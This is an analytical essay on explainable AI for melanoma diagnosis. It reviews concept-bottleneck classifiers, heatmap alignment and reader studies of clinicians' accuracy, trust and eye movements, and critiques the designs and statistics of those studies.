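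The system diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma criteria. It then names the criteria, describes the evidence as strong or weak, and draws a polygon around the hottest part of each heatmap. Chanda and colleagues chose polygons because two advising dermatologists said that coloured heatmaps hid the lesion, which made them keep switching back to the original photograph.

### Does the diagnosis rest on the criteria?

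TCAV tests a trained network, which may have learned to diagnose lesions without using the concepts. In Chanda and colleagues' system, by contrast, a fixed rule determines the diagnosis from the criteria the system detects. If it detects grey patterns, white lines and no other melanoma criterion, cancelling either detection changes the diagnosis from melanoma to naevus. Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck, because the image can affect the diagnosis only through the named criteria.

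The rule doesn't guarantee that an output called "grey patterns" responds to grey patterns. The dermatologists chose criteria to justify a diagnosis they already knew, so the labels follow the diagnosis closely. If ink appeared beside many of the melanomas, the network could learn to raise the scores for several melanoma criteria whenever it detected ink. Two of those criteria would be enough for a melanoma diagnosis, so the network could diagnose melanoma from ink while its explanation named two clinical features. The penalty for misplaced heat discourages this, but only to the extent that Grad-CAM faithfully shows what each output depends on. Erasing the grey area from a photograph would be a more direct test. If the output responds to grey patterns, its score should fall while most of the others stay the same.

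Building the criteria into the system did not measurably reduce its accuracy. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 81%, compared with 80% for a ResNet-50 trained only on diagnoses.

### How closely did it match the clinicians?

In the first phase of their reader study, Chanda and colleagues asked clinicians to choose criteria for each lesion and outline them. The system's criteria had an average Dice coefficient of 0.27 with the clinicians' choices. This coefficient is twice the number of shared criteria divided by the combined length of the two lists. For example, if a clinician chooses two criteria and the system detects three, with one in common, the coefficient is 2 · 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.4.

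Chanda and colleagues describe the alignment as strong because the overlap between pairs of clinicians was only 0.28. The comparison is fair, but it also shows how little the clinicians agreed. The median overlap was close to zero both between the system and clinicians and between pairs of clinicians, so about half the time there was almost no overlap. The system matched the clinicians better when both diagnosed melanoma (0.46) than when both diagnosed naevus (0.23).

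The average Dice coefficient between the heatmaps and the regions that dermatologists outlined was 0.48 for the network whose training directly rewarded heat in those regions, and 0.39 for the ordinary ResNet-50. The gain is modest given that training. Most of the overlap was there without it, possibly just because both the heat and the outlines tend to lie on the lesion.

The difference was much larger when the researchers divided the average heat inside the lesion by the average heat outside it, which gave a ratio of 35.9 for their system and 4.1 for the ordinary network. The 4.1 can't be a simple average over the 196 test images, because four of the ordinary network's images had ratios above 300, enough to bring its average above 6. The ratio is also sensitive to tiny amounts of heat outside the lesion. If the heat inside averages 0.36, lowering the heat outside from 0.02 to 0.01 doubles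 the ratio from 18 to 36.

Chanda and colleagues conclude from the ratio that the ordinary network had learned false associations "significantly more often". This goes beyond the evidence. Training penalised their own network for heat outside the outlines, so its high ratio mainly shows that the training worked. To show that the training also reduced reliance on shortcuts, they would have to add ink or rulers to the same photographs and compare how much each network's output changed.

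They ran a deletion test, replacing the pixels marked as important with random values. But they compared the result with the ordinary network's, not with the effect of randomising an equal number of other pixels, so some of the change in the output could come from the random values themselves.

### The three-phase reader study

In 2022, 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, completed the study. Each diagnosed the same 15 images (14 lesions, one shown twice) in three phases at least two weeks apart. They worked alone in the first phase, saw the system's diagnosis in the second, and saw its diagnosis and explanation in the third. Nobody told them that the images were the same.

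| Measure | No support | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Clinicians were clearly more accurate when they saw the classifier's diagnosis. Adding the explanation raised accuracy by a further 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Clinicians agreed with the classifier significantly more often when they saw explanations. Their agreement with wrong diagnoses also rose, by 4.8 points in the paired comparison, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 10.9, so the true effect could range from a small benefit to considerable harm.

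If the agreement rates are accurate, they would explain why accuracy hardly changed. If the system was right about 81% of the images, explanations would have added about 1.5 correct diagnoses per 100 by persuading clinicians to accept the system's correct diagnoses, and removed about 0.9 by persuading them to accept its wrong ones. This calculation is rough, and the second number depends on the uncertain increase above.

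Clinicians who regularly discussed dermoscopy in a scientific setting seemed to gain more from the explanations. Those who rarely performed dermoscopy were the most accurate group when they saw only the diagnosis, but their accuracy fell the most when they also saw explanations. The correlation between experience and benefit was weak (0.2), but it suggests that criteria are less useful to people who can't confidently check them.

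### Higher trust

Clinicians rated their confidence in their own diagnosis and their trust in the system's diagnosis from 1 to 10. Chanda and colleagues report that explanations increased confidence by 12% and trust by 18%, both highly significant. Combining the average ratings they give for different groups of images yields smaller increases of 3–4% each, from about 7.5 to 7.8 for confidence and from about 6.7 to 7.0 for trust.

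The larger percentages may be averages of each image's percentage change, which exaggerate an increase. For example, if one rating rises from 4 to 8 and another falls from 8 to 4, the average rating is unchanged, but the average percentage change is +25%.

Clinicians' trust would be useful if it were higher for diagnoses that deserved it, but it was about the same when the system indicated that it had found only weak evidence. The average trust rating was 6.96 for those images and 6.95 for the others. Clinicians were slightly less confident in their own diagnoses when the system was uncertain.

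Trust depended more on whether the explanation matched what the clinician already thought. When the clinician and the system both diagnosed melanoma, trust was higher if their criteria were similar (correlation 0.23). For naevi the correlation was slightly negative. Chanda and colleagues suspect this was because the system often explained a naevus as a "melanoma simulator", a label that one annotator had used for most naevi and many participants rejected. In both cases, clinicians were responding to how plausible the explanation seemed, and could not see whether the network had used the criteria given in it.

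### Eye movements and a small gain in accuracy

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a clearer benefit. They had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images each, half melanomas and half naevi, while a webcam or eye tracker recorded their eye movements. The dermatologists first saw the images with only the system's diagnosis, and at least two weeks later saw the same images with explanations.

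With explanations, dermatologists' average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. This 2.8-point increase was statistically significant, though 20 dermatologists did worse and 22 did the same. With eight lesions of each kind, one more correct diagnosis raises balanced accuracy by 6.25 points, so the average gain was a little under half a correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Among the 25 who used the dedicated device, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, which was not significant in such a small group.

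Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why accuracy improved this time. The participants diagnosed the lesions without having to rate their trust or confidence. The system was more accurate, at 86.5% on images from the same sources as its training data, and it showed only its most confident explanation. The researchers found no relation between the benefit and years of experience.

The fixed order of the phases is another possible reason in both studies. Participants saw the explanations after they had already diagnosed the same lesions with the system's help. Chanda and colleagues cite research showing that doctors remember medical images poorly, but participants could have improved with practice without recognising any of the lesions. Showing the explanations first to half the participants would have separated the effect of practice from that of the explanations.

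Some of the gain could also have come from participants deferring to the system, which was more accurate than the average participant. Anyone who followed it more often would probably have improved, even without looking at the explanation. In the cases with eye-tracking data, agreement with the system rose from 85.5% (644 of 753) to 87.4% (658 of 753).

The table shows the average number of fixations per image. A fixation is a brief pause of the eyes on one point.

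| Tracking method and support | Reader agreed with the system | Reader disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Webcam, diagnosis only | 8.2 | 13.4 |
| Webcam, diagnosis and explanation | 9.8 | 17.1 |
| Device, diagnosis only | 19.4 | 24.9 |
| Device, diagnosis and explanation | 22.6 | 28.7 |

Dermatologists looked at more points when they disagreed with the system, whether or not they saw an explanation. Chanda and colleagues interpret this as greater mental effort. A surprising diagnosis may have made dermatologists look again, or looking longer may have given them reasons to disagree. Difficult lesions could also cause both the disagreement and the extra looking. Dermatologists also looked at more points in the explanation phase, but this doesn't show that the explanations were useful, because there was more on the screen to look at.

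The classifier now had separate outputs for the diagnosis and the criteria, so that it could learn from images without criteria labels. This matters for interpreting the explanations because the criteria no longer determined the diagnosis by a fixed rule, although both outputs used the same internal features.

Suppose one of those features, g, responds to grey patterns and another, k, responds to ink. The score for grey patterns is 4g, and the melanoma logit is 0.2g + 3k. In a photograph with both (g = 1 and k = 1), the system diagnoses melanoma and correctly reports grey patterns. Erasing the grey patterns lowers their score from 4 to 0, but the melanoma logit falls only from 3.2 to 3. The explanation would describe the lesion accurately, even though the grey patterns contributed little to the diagnosis. Nothing in the study suggests that the real network behaved this way, but its design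 doesn't prevent it.

### Catching the classifier's mistakes

Many studies of explanations measure what people think of them. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* (Allen, Yawson and colleagues, 2024), a review of image-based cancer diagnosis, found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, eight of which examined how people interact with the explanations. One of the eight, Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues' comparison of heatmap methods, recorded two dermatologists' preferences.

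Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, explained diagnoses with artificial images of similar lesions that the classifier would put in the same class or a different one. In a survey of experts, beginners and people without training, these explanations increased trust and confidence. *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025) uses a language model to turn detected concepts into a diagnostic report, and three dermatologists praised its interpretability. However, a report may be easy to follow even if it misstates how the classifier reached its diagnosis.

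An explanation can improve diagnosis without closely reflecting how the classifier works. In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) combine concepts and heatmaps to produce simple line drawings, which helped lay people diagnose skin lesions. They describe the drawing step as a rationalisation that goes beyond the original prediction model. A drawing that makes a symptom easier to see could help someone reach the right diagnosis even if the classifier didn't rely on that symptom.

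Catching mistakes is harder, partly because a wrong diagnosis can come with a correct description. Suppose the system calls a naevus a melanoma because it has a grey area and some white lines. A dermatologist who checks the explanation will find both features where the polygons are, and she may take this as confirmation of the diagnosis. To catch the error, she would have to notice what the explanation leaves out, such as the symmetry of the whole lesion.

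The 2024 reader study by Chanda and colleagues measured agreement with wrong diagnoses, but without a clear result. Their 2025 study found no significant difference between its two phases for wrong predictions, but this comparison appears among the eye-tracking results, so it doesn't establish whether readers caught more errors. Both studies included few errors. If the systems were as accurate on the study images as in testing, a participant would have seen about three wrong diagnoses among 15 images in the first study and about two among 16 in the second.

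A study of error detection would need many more wrong diagnoses, including some with convincing explanations. It should also record how often each reader makes the same mistakes without the classifier's help, since a lesion that misleads the classifier may mislead dermatologists too. Another group of readers could see the same diagnoses, justified with criteria and outlines supplied by another dermatologist. If this group trusted the system as much and caught as many errors as the group with real explanations, the benefit would come from the clinical description, not from insight into the classifier.
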